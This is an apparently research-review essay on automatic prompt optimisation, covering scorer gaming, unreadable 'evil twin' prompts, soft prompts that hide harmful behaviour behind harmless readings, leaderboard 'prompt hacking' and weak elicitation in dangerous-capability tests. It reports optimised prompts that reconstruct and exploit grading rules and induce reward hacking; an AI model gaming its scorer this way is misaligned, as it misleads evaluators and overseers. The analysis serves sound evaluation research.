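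Some runs of the slot search collapsed when they started from a prompt that fixed rules had already adapted to the model's profile. On the financial task, where the default scored 0.667, three of five random seeds ended between 0.13 and 0.14, about the lowest score the rules gave, and the other two ended near 0.57. On the contract task, one of three seeds collapsed. The collapsed runs used the same division into slots that Yang and Li credit with preventing collapse. The runs differed in their starting prompt, which is the more likely cause.

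Many of these comparisons used only 20 test questions, too few to measure a right-or-wrong score to within ten points. The noise band of 0.007 covers only variation between repeated runs on the same 20 questions, so it doesn't show how much the result would change with different questions. The null results therefore don't rule out real gains of a few points.

A gain can also depend on the prompt's exact wording. Scoring a few paraphrases of the winning prompt tests for this. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found in their clinical tasks that a more accurate prompt was not necessarily more stable under paraphrase.

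### Three kinds of headroom

Yang and Li explain their null results by dividing headroom into three kinds:

- **Knowledge headroom.** The model lacks a fact or ability.
- **Physical headroom.** The model runs out of space for its input or output.
- **Protocol headroom.** The model misreads the instructions or answers in the wrong format.

They argue that prompt optimisation can help only with the last of these. Strictly, then, points lost to missing knowledge or lack of space are not headroom, since a better prompt could not recover them.

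When answers were limited to 150 tokens, the score fell to 0.15, and none of six methods for choosing or optimising the prompt raised it.

The evidence on knowledge is weaker. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, all six methods answered two or three out of 30 questions correctly. These numbers are too small to detect a modest improvement. On 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond, GEPA accepted no revisions in 28 attempts. Yang and Li conclude that the model lacked knowledge, but the search may have missed a good prompt, as GEPA did on AIME in Gao and colleagues' tests.

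Yang and Li's experiments did not isolate format errors, but Giummarra and colleagues report a case where such errors may have affected accuracy. GEPA's MATH-500 prompt for DeepSeek included instructions to give only the final answer, use exact values instead of decimals, and write multiple-choice answers in the expected form. The share of answers in a readable format rose from 90.4% to 94.0%, which could account for much of the 5.6-point gain in accuracy.

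### When the prompt learns the scorer

In Yang and Li's tests with OpenAI's gpt-6, GEPA found a large gain on the financial task. Part of the winning prompt described the scoring rules, which GEPA had reconstructed from feedback on failed answers. That part included the required format for summaries, the exact names of the financial measures, and a warning that violations would fail.

The published figures for this gain do not agree. The main text reports a gain of 0.14, but the scores it gives, 0.704 for the default prompt and 0.891 for GEPA's, differ by 0.187. An appendix gives the winning prompt a score of 0.844, which matches the reported gain. Yang and Li do not explain the 0.891, so 0.14 is the better-supported figure.

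To measure the effect of the copied rules, they deleted the section containing them and ran the prompt again. The score fell from 0.844 to 0.809, so they attribute 0.035 of the gain to gaming the scorer and the other 0.105 to better instructions. This split is uncertain. The format score was perfect both times, and the whole loss came from measured accuracy, which fell from 0.69 to 0.62, a difference of one or two answers on 20 questions. Some of the deleted rules may also have been legitimate, since a user might want those exact names.

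Deleting suspicious lines from a prompt works best with a second measure of success that the search did not use. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the parts of GEPA's prompts that described an exploit. The flawed reward fell, but true performance rose and the task model used the exploit less often. But they had told the language model which exploit to look for, which an evaluator often won't know.

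A model judge also needs testing on fresh cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt the developers had tuned on 15 cases. The judge agreed with human labels on 80% of those cases, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the 15 tuning cases, the judge agreed with human labels on about 41% of the other 39.

Some prompts raise a score only by making one answer more common. Of Marchenko and Somov's 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments, 31 significantly changed accuracy on the class (toxic or harmless) that the model handled worse, but none significantly raised the average accuracy over the two classes. As a control, the researchers used one-line edits that changed only how strict the model should be when unsure. An optimised prompt should outperform these edits before anyone credits it with improving the model's judgement.

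A higher score may also hide losses on requirements that it does not measure. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) used automatic checks to test whether the task model's outputs met such requirements before and after optimisation. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose substantially, but new violations exceeded the noise level in all 36 comparisons. Across HotpotQA and another question-answering task, the optimised prompt still contained the requirement's key phrase in 61 of 63 cases, so reading the prompt would not have revealed the problem.

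### A checklist for published gains

1. What was the default prompt, and did the researchers run it on the same questions, model version, settings and day as the winner?
2. How many candidates did the winner beat, and how large a gain would chance have produced?
3. Did the researchers choose the final prompt before looking at any test scores?
4. Are there enough test questions for a gain of this size, and does it recur when the search starts again with a new seed?
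5. Would a simpler change, such as a line about the answer format or a higher reasoning setting, achieve the same gain?
6. Does the gain survive a second scorer and the removal of any lines that describe the first one?
7. Did the researchers check for losses that the score does not measure?

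## What winning prompts contain and whether they help other models

Even when a gain passes these checks, the reason the prompt works may be unclear. The prompt may contain guidance about the task, such as a method, that would help many models. Or it may suit how one model tends to respond, for example by triggering a style of answer that happens to score well. Reading the prompt may not show which explanation is right, because the text can be a poor guide to what the prompt does.

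### Unreadable twins of ordinary prompts

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for strings that make a model respond as it does to an ordinary prompt. For each of 100 instructions, they sampled 100 responses from Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model. They then used GCG, the gradient-guided token search, to find a prompt p that made those responses as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the responses to the original prompt, p*, and the responses to p:

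KL = the average of log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) over responses d sampled under p*.

The divergence is zero if both prompts give every response the same probability.

For "Name two ways to aerate soil.", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. GPT-4's guess at the prompt, based on the same 100 responses, was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a divergence of 19.4. A typical response to the original prompt is therefore about 40 times less probable under the gibberish than under the original, and over 200 million times less probable under GPT-4's sensible question. These factors are for whole responses, so small differences at each token multiply.

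The twins also worked on other models. GPT-4 rated how faithfully each response answered the original instruction. On Vicuna-7B itself, 71 of the 100 twins got the top rating, compared with 75 on Google's Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku.

Many twins keep the main words of the original prompt, such as "aerate soil", which may explain much of this transfer. But the odd tokens matter too. When the researchers replaced single tokens with a placeholder for an unknown word, the responses generally changed more for the twins than for the originals. Shuffling the tokens affected twins less than ordinary prompts on the Pythia models, but more on Mistral.

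### Why unnatural text works

Many different prompts can have nearly the same effect, and most of them are not sentences. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) argue in *BayesPrompt* that this makes the search ill-posed, meaning the objective does not single out one prompt. A search that only makes the desired response probable does not favor readable text. Their method instead samples from a probability distribution over prompts, and it produces prompts that are both effective and readable.

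*Why is prompting hard?* (2025) studies models that predict sequences of zeros and ones, a setting small enough to score every possible prompt. Among prompts of at most five symbols, the one that did best on a sample was usually the true best. Among longer prompts, many were almost tied, and the apparent winner was often far from the true best. The exact wording of a winning prompt can therefore depend largely on the sample used to choose it.

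Models can also extract meaning from text that looks like noise. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), researchers replaced readable passages with garbled versions and asked models questions about them. The models kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on a set of arithmetic problems.

Models still seem to process garbled prompts differently from ordinary language. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and relatively rare nouns, and that a small subset of a model's activations clearly separates them from natural prompts. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites earlier evidence that the two kinds of text often follow different paths through a model's layers.

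### Soft prompts that read as something else

Soft prompts are even harder to interpret. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained them on five classification tasks with GPT-2 Large and penalised vectors that moved away from the embeddings of a chosen text. They used 62 texts unrelated to the tasks, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. After training, they read each soft prompt by replacing every vector with the nearest token.

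On SST-2's film reviews, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, and the resulting prompt overlapped with the chosen text by 98%. Across all five tasks, the overlap averaged 94% and accuracy fell by less than 2%. One prompt that sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another, which rated film reviews, read as a line of computer code. Texts that described the task correctly worked no better than irrelevant ones.

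Khashabi and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the embedding space. Infinitely many vectors are closest to the same token, so they all map to that token, but the model's layers can turn small differences between them into large differences in output. The effect was stronger in larger models, which lost less accuracy on SST-2 (0.2% for the largest GPT-2, compared with 1.2% for the smallest).

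The experiment shows that someone could hide a harmful soft prompt behind a harmless reading. The researchers deliberately steered these prompts towards misleading texts, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. Other ways of reading soft prompts may work better. One inserts the soft prompt's activations into a second prompt that asks the model to describe the task. But *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) reports that no reliable method of translating soft prompts into text exists yet.

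### Readable prompts that mislead

People can read a discrete prompt exactly as the model receives it, but even fluent text can mislead them about why it works. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write system messages about tone, ritual or persona, and rejected any that contained words related to the task. Over three rounds, they kept the best-scoring messages and had the model vary them.

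With Qwen3.5-27B as the task model, these irrelevant prompts averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks. PromptWizard, which searches for relevant prompts, averaged 68.0%, and the best of seven standard prompting techniques averaged 60.1%. On three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts scored within about a point of the best alternative.

Most of these prompts worked badly on other benchmarks. On OLMo-3-7B, a prompt found for medical questions scored 14% on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, compared with 90% for the prompt found for GSM8K. But when the researchers searched for a single irrelevant prompt to use on all seven benchmarks, they found one that averaged 73.3% on Qwen3.5-27B, as good as the prompts found separately for each benchmark. A prompt may therefore transfer badly just because the search didn't select for prompts that work on other benchmarks.

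In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the text of the irrelevant prompts with gibberish but kept the few English words that set the output format. On the science questions in GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with the gibberish prompts, compared with 54.4% with the readable irrelevant prompts and 41.1% with the best standard technique. The personas and rituals therefore added nothing there, and the format instructions may account for most of the gain. The standard techniques' low scores on GSM8K fit this explanation. Qwen3.5-27B scored at most 83% with them, less than the much smaller OLMo-3-7B scored with an irrelevant prompt, so it probably lost points for the form or length of its answers rather than for its arithmetic.

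Reading a prompt works better when the prompt has to teach the model a new behaviour. In Biddulph and Carroll's tests, GEPA prompts that caused frequent reward hacking usually described the exploit in plain words. But a prompt may leave out behaviour the model already shows. In an early version of one test, the exploit was to avoid self-criticism, but the task model rarely criticised its own answers whatever the prompt, so the optimised prompts did not need to discourage it. In rare cases, prompts induced hacking indirectly, without describing it.

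### The chess benchmark

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares the prompts that different optimisers found for eight frozen models. The researchers took 1,118 puzzles from the website Lichess and used half to search for prompts and half to test them. The model receives the position as text and a list of legal moves. Each puzzle requires one to five moves and counts as solved only if every move matches the reference solution.

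All six optimisers started from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." COPRO rewrites the instruction, and two "bootstrap" methods add solved examples. GEPA, MIPROv2 and SIMBA can do both. SIMBA compares successful and failed attempts, then adds either a rule or an example. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved, averaged over three runs, with the best optimiser for each model.

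| Task model | Default | Best optimiser | Optimised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30 | SIMBA | 33.87 | +7.57 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27 | GEPA | 9.30 | +2.03 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47 | GEPA | 10.44 | +1.97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49 | GEPA | 16.28 | +1.79 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90 | SIMBA | 32.74 | +0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63 | GEPA | 12.28 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84 | SIMBA | 5.90 | +0.06 |
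| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72 | GEPA | 31.48 | −0.24 |

Only the first four models improved significantly. For GPT-5.6 Luna, two optimisers never selected a new prompt over the original, and the other four optimisers' prompts lowered the average score.

Lesort and colleagues did not correct their significance tests for multiple comparisons. Of the 43 combinations of model and optimiser in which at least one run changed the prompt, 14 showed a significant gain. Chance would produce about two, so some of the gains are very probably real. But DeepSeek's gain comes from only one of its six optimisers. The tests also don't account for variation between sets of puzzles. A two-point gain is only about 11 puzzles, while Flash Lite's gain is 42 and much harder to attribute to chance.

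### What the chess prompts contained

Flash Lite's winning prompts averaged 930 characters, of which 78% were examples and 22% chess advice. One consisted of the original instruction and three solved positions, with no advice. The other optimisers' results also suggest that this model benefited mainly from examples. The two bootstrap methods and MIPROv2, which all add examples, raised its score by six to seven points. COPRO, which changes only the instruction, added 2.8 points, and GEPA added 0.7.

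A model can hardly learn chess from three solved positions, so Flash Lite must already have been able to find many of these moves. It is less clear how the examples helped. They may have prevented some unusable answers, since 4.9% of the model's answers under the default prompt were illegal moves or badly formatted.

The winning GEPA prompts for other models were longer, averaging 2,109 to 3,626 characters. They combined chess advice, such as looking at forcing moves first, with formatting rules and a role for the model to play.

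Most of the gains came on puzzles with a Lichess rating below 2,200. Harder puzzles in this set need three to five moves. The models found more of the individual moves in these puzzles but rarely found the whole sequence.

### Transfer to other models and to real play

To test transfer, the researchers took the best-scoring prompt from each of seven models and ran it unchanged on the others. GPT-5.6 Luna received prompts but supplied none, because its best prompt was the original. Scores rose in 31 of the 49 prompt-model pairs, fell in 16 and did not change in two. The results are not independent, because each prompt and each model appears in several pairs.

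The prompt found for Jev 1.13 raised the scores of all seven other models, by 0.18 to 3.10 points. It brought DeepSeek V4 Pro to 17.59%, higher than any optimiser achieved on DeepSeek directly. But the prompt found for Flash Lite, which had produced the largest gain, lowered the scores of five of the seven other models.

Unlike the other models, Jev picks a move from the list instead of generating text, so it cannot answer with an illegal move. Since its output format needs no correcting, a prompt search on Jev can raise performance only by improving the choice of move. That may be why the prompt found on Jev worked so well on other models, though a single case cannot establish this.

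The researchers also tested whether the prompts improved actual play. Three of the models that had improved on puzzles played up to ten moves against the chess engine Stockfish from each of ten starting positions, three times each. The main measure was regret, which is how much worse Stockfish rated the model's move than its own best move, in hundredths of a pawn.

| Task model | Mean regret, default | Mean regret, optimised | Median, default | Median, optimised |
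|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 56 | 53 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,608 | 4,517 | 47 | 33 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7,094 | 7,030 | 71 | 48 |

None of the reductions in mean regret was significant. This is only weak evidence that the prompts don't help in play, because a few moves that miss or allow checkmate dominate the means for DeepSeek and Qwen. Both models also lost by checkmate less often with the optimised prompts, DeepSeek in 6 games instead of 9 and Qwen in 9 instead of 14. But advice that suits puzzles may well be less useful in a game, because most game positions lack the winning tactic that every puzzle has.

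### Which edits go with gains

Another way to study a winning prompt is to look at the edits that produced it. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* compares 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from MIPROv2, across five task models and 11 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each prompt on 12 features, and a separate program searched the added text for certain phrases. The table shows the four associations that the paper reports as statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The change is the difference in accuracy gain between edits with and without the feature, in percentage points.

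| Edit | Tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|
| More prompting to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential, such as joining the last letters of words | +6.2 |
| More redundant or irrelevant information | Sequential | −6.0 |
| Added reminders such as "make sure to" | Arithmetic | −10.3 |
| Added demands to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 |

The arithmetic result comes mostly from one benchmark. The difference was 27.7 points on MultiArith but 1.9 on GSM8K, and a table in the paper marks the combined result as uncorrected. The models already averaged 97% on these tasks, so edits could lower accuracy much more than they could raise it. The result for redundant information is also doubtful. The paper uses word count to cross-check that rating, but longer prompts were associated with better results on sequential tasks.

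These are observational data, because the optimiser chose the edits. It may add reminders mainly when the current prompt is failing, which would link reminders with poor results even if they had no effect. The paper tries to correct for this by giving more weight to edits that were unlikely given the earlier prompt's length and examples, the room for improvement, the model and the benchmark. But it has no measure of the failures the optimiser had seen. It is also hard to separate the effects of reminders from those of phrases about step-by-step reasoning, because the optimiser added both in 24% of the pairs. To learn what a reminder does, researchers would have to add it to a random half of otherwise identical prompts.

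### Separating task guidance from a model's habits

Researchers can test a prompt directly by deleting parts of it (ablation) or giving it to other models (transfer). Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) used both methods in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*. For four small models, they found programming questions on which turning on reasoning mode changed the answer from wrong to right or the reverse. They then had larger models analyze these cases and condense the lessons into short advice. In one prompt, the advice for predicting which error a program will raise was to trace the program step by step and check the types of its values first.

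The table shows the average gain in percentage points, with reasoning mode off, from advice based on a model's own answers and from advice based on another model's. It covers 228 transfer tests.

| Task | Own advice | Another model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting errors | +6.0 | +4.4 |
| Writing code | +3.6 | +2.7 |
| Inferring a program's input | +3.5 | −0.7 |
| Predicting a program's output | +0.8 | −0.7 |
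| All tests | +3.5 | +1.3 |

About three quarters of the gain on the first two tasks carried over, as one would expect from guidance about the task. None of the gain on inferring inputs carried over, so that advice seems to have suited only the model it came from.

The ablation partly supports this reading. Removing the advice on what to do lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 4.5 points on the three tasks tested. Removing the warnings lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points on predicting errors and writing code, but raised it by 3.6 points on inferring inputs. Some of the warnings for that task apparently hurt even the models that had given rise to them. However, Faisal and colleagues generated new prompts after each removal, so part of these differences may come from other changes in wording.

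They also asked whether advice transfers because models make the same mistakes. The advice corrected only 21.3% of the answers both models had got wrong, but 47.3% of those only the receiving model had got wrong. Shared mistakes therefore do not seem to explain the transfer. But questions another model can answer are probably easier, and some wrong answers would have become right if the model had simply tried again.

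A prompt that transfers to other models can also seem to contain guidance about the task when it doesn't. Models trained on similar text may respond to prompts in similar ways, which would explain why RLPrompt's gibberish and many of the evil twins worked across models. A prompt that exploits the scorer or corrects a common formatting error would also raise many models' scores without providing any information about the task.

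A prompt's failure to transfer is just as ambiguous, because the other model may already do what the prompt advises or may be too weak to do it. For example, RLPE's prompts transferred poorly outside the gpt-oss family, but that may be due to such differences between models rather than because the prompts fit only gpt-oss.

Ablation shows that a passage matters to a particular model, but not why. In Melcer and colleagues' study, the most important part of one prompt was a rule based on a false claim about the puzzles. Even wrong training answers did not significantly lower accuracy in that study. Deleting one passage at a time can also miss a useful passage when another has the same effect. For example, a prompt might contain two versions of the same advice, either of which is enough to raise accuracy from 60% to 70%. Deleting either one changes nothing, so both look useless, but deleting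 both lowers accuracy to 60%.

Biddulph and Carroll reduce this problem by testing combinations of deletions. A language model divides the prompt into segments and repeatedly proposes sets of them to delete, and the researchers keep the versions with the best trade-off between length and reward. This often shortened prompts substantially without lowering the reward, and sometimes raised it. The shortened prompts still contained the reward-hacking instructions, but many other instructions had no effect. In the example above, this method would keep one version of the advice and drop the other, but would not show that the two were interchangeable.

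Replacing a passage with irrelevant text of the same length is often more informative than deleting it. If the replacement works equally well, as the gibberish did on GPQA, the passage's meaning was not what helped. If the gain disappears, and the original passage also helps models from different families on new questions and under a second scorer, task guidance is the more likely explanation. The chess study meets only part of this standard, because it tested several model families but used the same 559 puzzles to choose the prompts and measure their transfer.

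## Using optimised prompts in model evaluations

A prompt can help one model and hurt another, so when a benchmark gives every model the same prompt, the scores depend partly on how well that prompt suits each model. Most public leaderboards work this way. An evaluator could instead search for a good prompt for each model. The scores would then be closer to the models' best performance, but they would also depend on how well each search went.

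Call a model's default score D, its score under the best prompt found E, and its gain G = E − D. For models A and B with the same default prompt,

D(A) − D(B) = (E(A) − E(B)) − (G(A) − G(B)).

If two models gain equally from better prompts, the gap between their scores is the same with a shared prompt as with optimised ones. Otherwise, the gap changes by the difference in their gains. On MMLU-Pro's exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.7% with a standard prompt and the much smaller Qwen3 4B scored 44.9%. With the best prompts tried, they scored 68.5% and 68.6%. Llama's 19.8-point lead disappeared because Qwen gained 23.7 points and Llama only 3.8.

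### Where the gap lay on HELM

Those scores come from Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, who tested six models on seven benchmarks within HELM, a widely used evaluation framework. Three benchmarks were general and four were medical. The researchers compared five ways of prompting:

- HELM's standard instruction, with no examples and no request for reasoning,
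- the same instruction in a template from DSPy, a toolkit for building and optimising prompts,
- the template with a request to reason step by step,
- BFRS, which adds up to three worked examples chosen by random search, and
- MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and examples together.

Both optimisers kept the request for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and the number of tokens each method added to HELM's prompt. The averages for BFRS and MIPROv2 are recalculated from the six models' scores.

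| Method | All six models | Qwen3 4B | o3 Mini | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 60.5 | 47.8 | 70.9 | 0 |
| DSPy template | 61.4 | 49.3 | 73.2 | 138 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 59.0 | 72.7 | 164 |
| BFRS | 66.5 | 60.3 | 73.1 | 1,741 |
| MIPROv2 | 66.2 | 60.4 | 73.1 | 1,816 |

The best method for each model scored about six points higher on average than HELM's prompt, though choosing it by test score slightly inflates the gain. Nearly all of the gain came from asking for reasoning, which raised the mean from 61.4% to 66.2%. The two optimisers together averaged 66.3%.

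Most of the measured gap therefore came from a default prompt that let models answer without working through the problem. OpenAI's o3 Mini fits this explanation, since it already reasons before it answers and did not score higher when asked to reason. For the other models, one standard line of text fixed much of the shortfall, which makes that part "spurious" in METR's terms.

A matched comparison on MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations from patient notes, supports the same conclusion. Aali and colleagues ran the optimised prompts with and without the reasoning request, keeping the instructions and examples the same. Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% across the three prompts without reasoning and 21.7% across the three with it. The standard prompt, one of the three without reasoning, scored 4.7%, so the two optimised ones must have averaged about 11%. The optimisers' instructions and examples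 helped Qwen, but much less than the request to reason did.

These searches were short, so longer ones may still be useful. BFRS tried 16 combinations and MIPROv2 tried 13, with no more than 100 validation questions. On MMLU-Pro they had only 35 training and 35 validation questions, and MIPROv2's prompt for Llama scored 56.5%, eight points below HELM's standard prompt. Search added more on IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. Qwen3 4B scored 75.3% there with step-by-step reasoning, 78.4% with GEPA and 78.8% with MIPROv2.

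The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and five of the six did not reason by default. Leading models now usually do, so a plain prompt probably understates their abilities less. But their reasoning-effort setting can create a similar gap, as it probably did for gpt-oss-20b in Singhal and colleagues' tests.

### How far the rankings moved

Switching to each model's best prompt changed the models' ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, GPT-4o rose from 81.1% to 90.7% and overtook Gemini 2.0 Flash, which barely moved from 84.0%. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13 points with the standard prompt but trailed it by 0.6 points with the best prompts. Noise could easily explain the 0.6-point gap, but not the loss of a 13-point lead.

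Optimising the prompts changed conclusions about particular tasks, but the six models' average scores across all seven benchmarks put them in the same order before and after. The gap between first and last shrank from 23.1 points to 12.8.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, found much larger changes. The team, from the software company SAP and Stanford University, tested five anonymised models from 2024 on three public datasets and five of SAP's own. They used TextGrad, with GPT-4o as the optimiser model, to optimise the instructions separately for each model.

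To compare rankings before and after, they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models. If C pairs keep their order and R pairs reverse it, then, without ties,

tau = (C − R) / (C + R).

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and zero on average if they are unrelated. Five models form ten pairs, so a tau of 0.4 means seven pairs kept their order and three reversed.

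| Dataset | Test examples | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routing requests to a digital assistant | 158 | 0.95 |
| Questions about product documentation | 61 | 0.53 |
| MMLU, five subjects | 833 | 0.40 |
| Extracting data from delivery notes | 96 | 0.40 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 0.11 |
| Turning requests into database queries | 56 | 0.00 |
| OpenbookQA, science questions | 500 | −0.11 |
| Questions to a product consultant | 74 | −0.40 |

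The mean is 0.23, so roughly 62% of pairs kept their order. Sadjoli and colleagues conclude that optimisation greatly affects rankings and should be a standard part of choosing a model for an application.

Tau is very noisy with so few models. For n models in random order, its variance is 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)). For n = 5 the standard deviation is 0.41, so a single dataset can easily produce a tau of 0.4 or −0.4 by chance. The mean of eight independent values would have a standard deviation of 0.14. The observed mean of 0.23 is 1.6 times that, which is only weak evidence that the old and new rankings are related.

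But a low tau may come from the choice of test questions rather than from the prompts. On GSM8K, the five default scores ranged from 80.7% to 85.0%, each with a standard error of about 2.2 points, so another 300 questions could easily have produced a different order with the same prompts. On the routing task, where the default scores ranged from 79% to 89% and optimisation changed little, the order hardly moved. As a control, evaluators could split the test questions in half and compute tau between the default rankings on the two halves, which would show how much reshuffling to expect from the questions alone.

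Two datasets have further problems. The published MMLU scores after optimisation are the same as those for GSM8K, and they give a tau of 0.2 instead of the reported 0.40. The database task's test set contained all 56 examples, including those used in the search. Sadjoli and colleagues also ran each optimisation only once.

Some individual gains are too large to attribute to chance. Model B went from 24.6% to 73.1% on delivery notes, and Model D from 81.3% to 93.0% on GSM8K. At least part of these gains came from output format. Model B had been returning empty results. On GSM8K, the scorer took the last number in each response as the answer. In one case Model D correctly calculated that 91 trees remained but ended its response with "after 10 years", so the scorer recorded 10. The optimised prompt told the model to put the answer at the end. Adding randomly chosen worked examples to the original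 prompt had already raised Model D's score to 92.0%.

Whether such a gain should count depends on what the ranking is for. A company gets no benefit from a correct answer if its software cannot parse the response. But if the purpose is to compare arithmetic ability, the default ranking was flawed because it depended partly on how the models worded their closing sentences, and a more tolerant scorer would have been a better remedy than a prompt search.

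### Moving up a leaderboard by choosing a prompt

Model rankings can change with the prompt even when no search algorithm is used. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. Many of these models take a short instruction describing the task. The researchers had language models write about 40 suitable instructions for each of 11 datasets, then tested six embedding models with all of them.

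The reported leaderboard scores often differed from what a typical instruction would give. The default instruction scored near the bottom of the range for some models on some tasks, and near the top for others. For most models, the reported score was usually above the model's median. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call selectively reporting a favourable prompt "prompt hacking", and note that it need not be deliberate. A developer may just report the wording that worked best during development.

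To see how far this could distort a ranking, they gave one model its best instructions and left the others with their defaults. With its best instructions, bge-large rose from fifth place to third. When they gave the other models their worst instructions instead, any of the six could come first, including bge-small, which normally came last.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen describe the second result as an upper limit, because no contributor to a public leaderboard controls rivals' prompts. The result does apply to a company that writes its own comparison and chooses every model's prompts. The first result is the more realistic danger, but it is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same scores to pick the best of about 40 instructions and to rank the models. The models tested were also small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters.

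### One prompt for all models or one for each

Sadjoli and colleagues argue for optimising each model's prompt because a company building an application will do so anyway. A ranking based on a prompt the company will never use could lead it to reject the best model. On delivery notes, Model B scored 24.6%, which would have ruled it out, but a different instruction brought it within about six points of Model D's 79.4%.

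HELM's designers, by contrast, chose simple prompts to encourage models that do not require "model-specific incantations", as Aali and colleagues recount. On this view, the need for a special prompt is a weakness that the score should reflect. Most people type plain questions and never run a prompt search, so a plain prompt is also closer to ordinary use. A fixed prompt also lets anyone add a new model to the leaderboard under the same conditions.

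Supporters of optimisation can reply that no fixed prompt is neutral. Its writer has probably tried it on some models and not others, and a small choice such as not asking for reasoning favours models that reason unprompted. The extra cost can also be small. No search in the HELM study cost more than $10, so running two optimisers for six models on seven benchmarks (84 searches) would cost at most $840.

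But optimising each prompt makes comparisons unfair in a new way, because the score also depends on how well the search worked. Llama's eight-point loss on MMLU-Pro, for example, was caused by one bad MIPROv2 prompt. An optimiser model may also write instructions that suit some task models better than others.

Equal budgets remove part of this problem. Every model should get the same starting prompt, training questions, optimiser model and number of rollouts. An answer from a large model may cost many times more than one from a small model, so a buyer may prefer to spend the same amount of money on each. Either way, the default prompt should stay among the candidates. Running several searches per model would show how much of the difference between models' scores comes from luck.

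Publishing both the default and the elicited score serves both purposes. A high default score shows that a model works well with a plain request, while a much higher elicited score shows that work on the prompt improves its performance. The elicited score alone would not distinguish a model that always performs well from one that needs 1,800 tokens of instructions and examples to do so.

For a general leaderboard, improving the shared prompt and the scorer should come first. Asking every model to reason captured nearly all of the average gain on HELM, added only 164 tokens and kept the conditions equal. Searching for a separate prompt for each model is then most useful for a second column of scores, or for choosing a model for one particular job.

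### When a low score is the argument for safety

A poor prompt may give a model the wrong rank on a leaderboard, or make a dangerous model look safe in a test for dangerous capabilities. Developers test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a score below some threshold can justify releasing a model with fewer safeguards. Their conclusion about safety then depends on how hard they tried to get a high score.

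*AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a forum post, gives two examples of how much elicitation effort matters. Meta used weak elicitation on some cybersecurity tests, and when other researchers repeated one set with better methods, performance rose from 5% to 100%. According to the post, the model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, but Meta's tests could not rule them out. Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests. The gap of 0.30 between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Some of these gains may have come from tools and scaffolding rather than prompts.

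The second example shows why evaluators need two kinds of measurement. Anthropic's unchanged set-up may have been adequate to show that Sonnet 3.7 was slightly better than its predecessor, but it was a poor guide to how much either model could do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends both "proper elicitation of model capabilities" and "consistent testing protocols across models". An evaluator can do both by using a fixed set-up to track progress and making a separate, stronger attempt at elicitation to compare the model with the threshold.

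In its 2024 guidelines, METR asks evaluators to improve a model's performance on a set of development tasks and then score it on a different set. Evaluators should correct spurious failures even during the final test, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. They should try to overcome real failures on the development tasks but leave those in the final test uncorrected.

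METR also describes an intermediate group called "tradeoffs", where a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. An instruction to work faster would help there but could cause mistakes elsewhere. A prompt search on a narrow set of tasks could easily find such an instruction. METR's advice to check for a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test therefore applies here.

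At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. METR suggests that another team later try to prove them wrong. For short tasks, an automatic prompt search could do this check cheaply. If $10 of searching raised the score by ten points on new questions, the declaration would have been mistaken. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and had not used them in a full evaluation when it published them.

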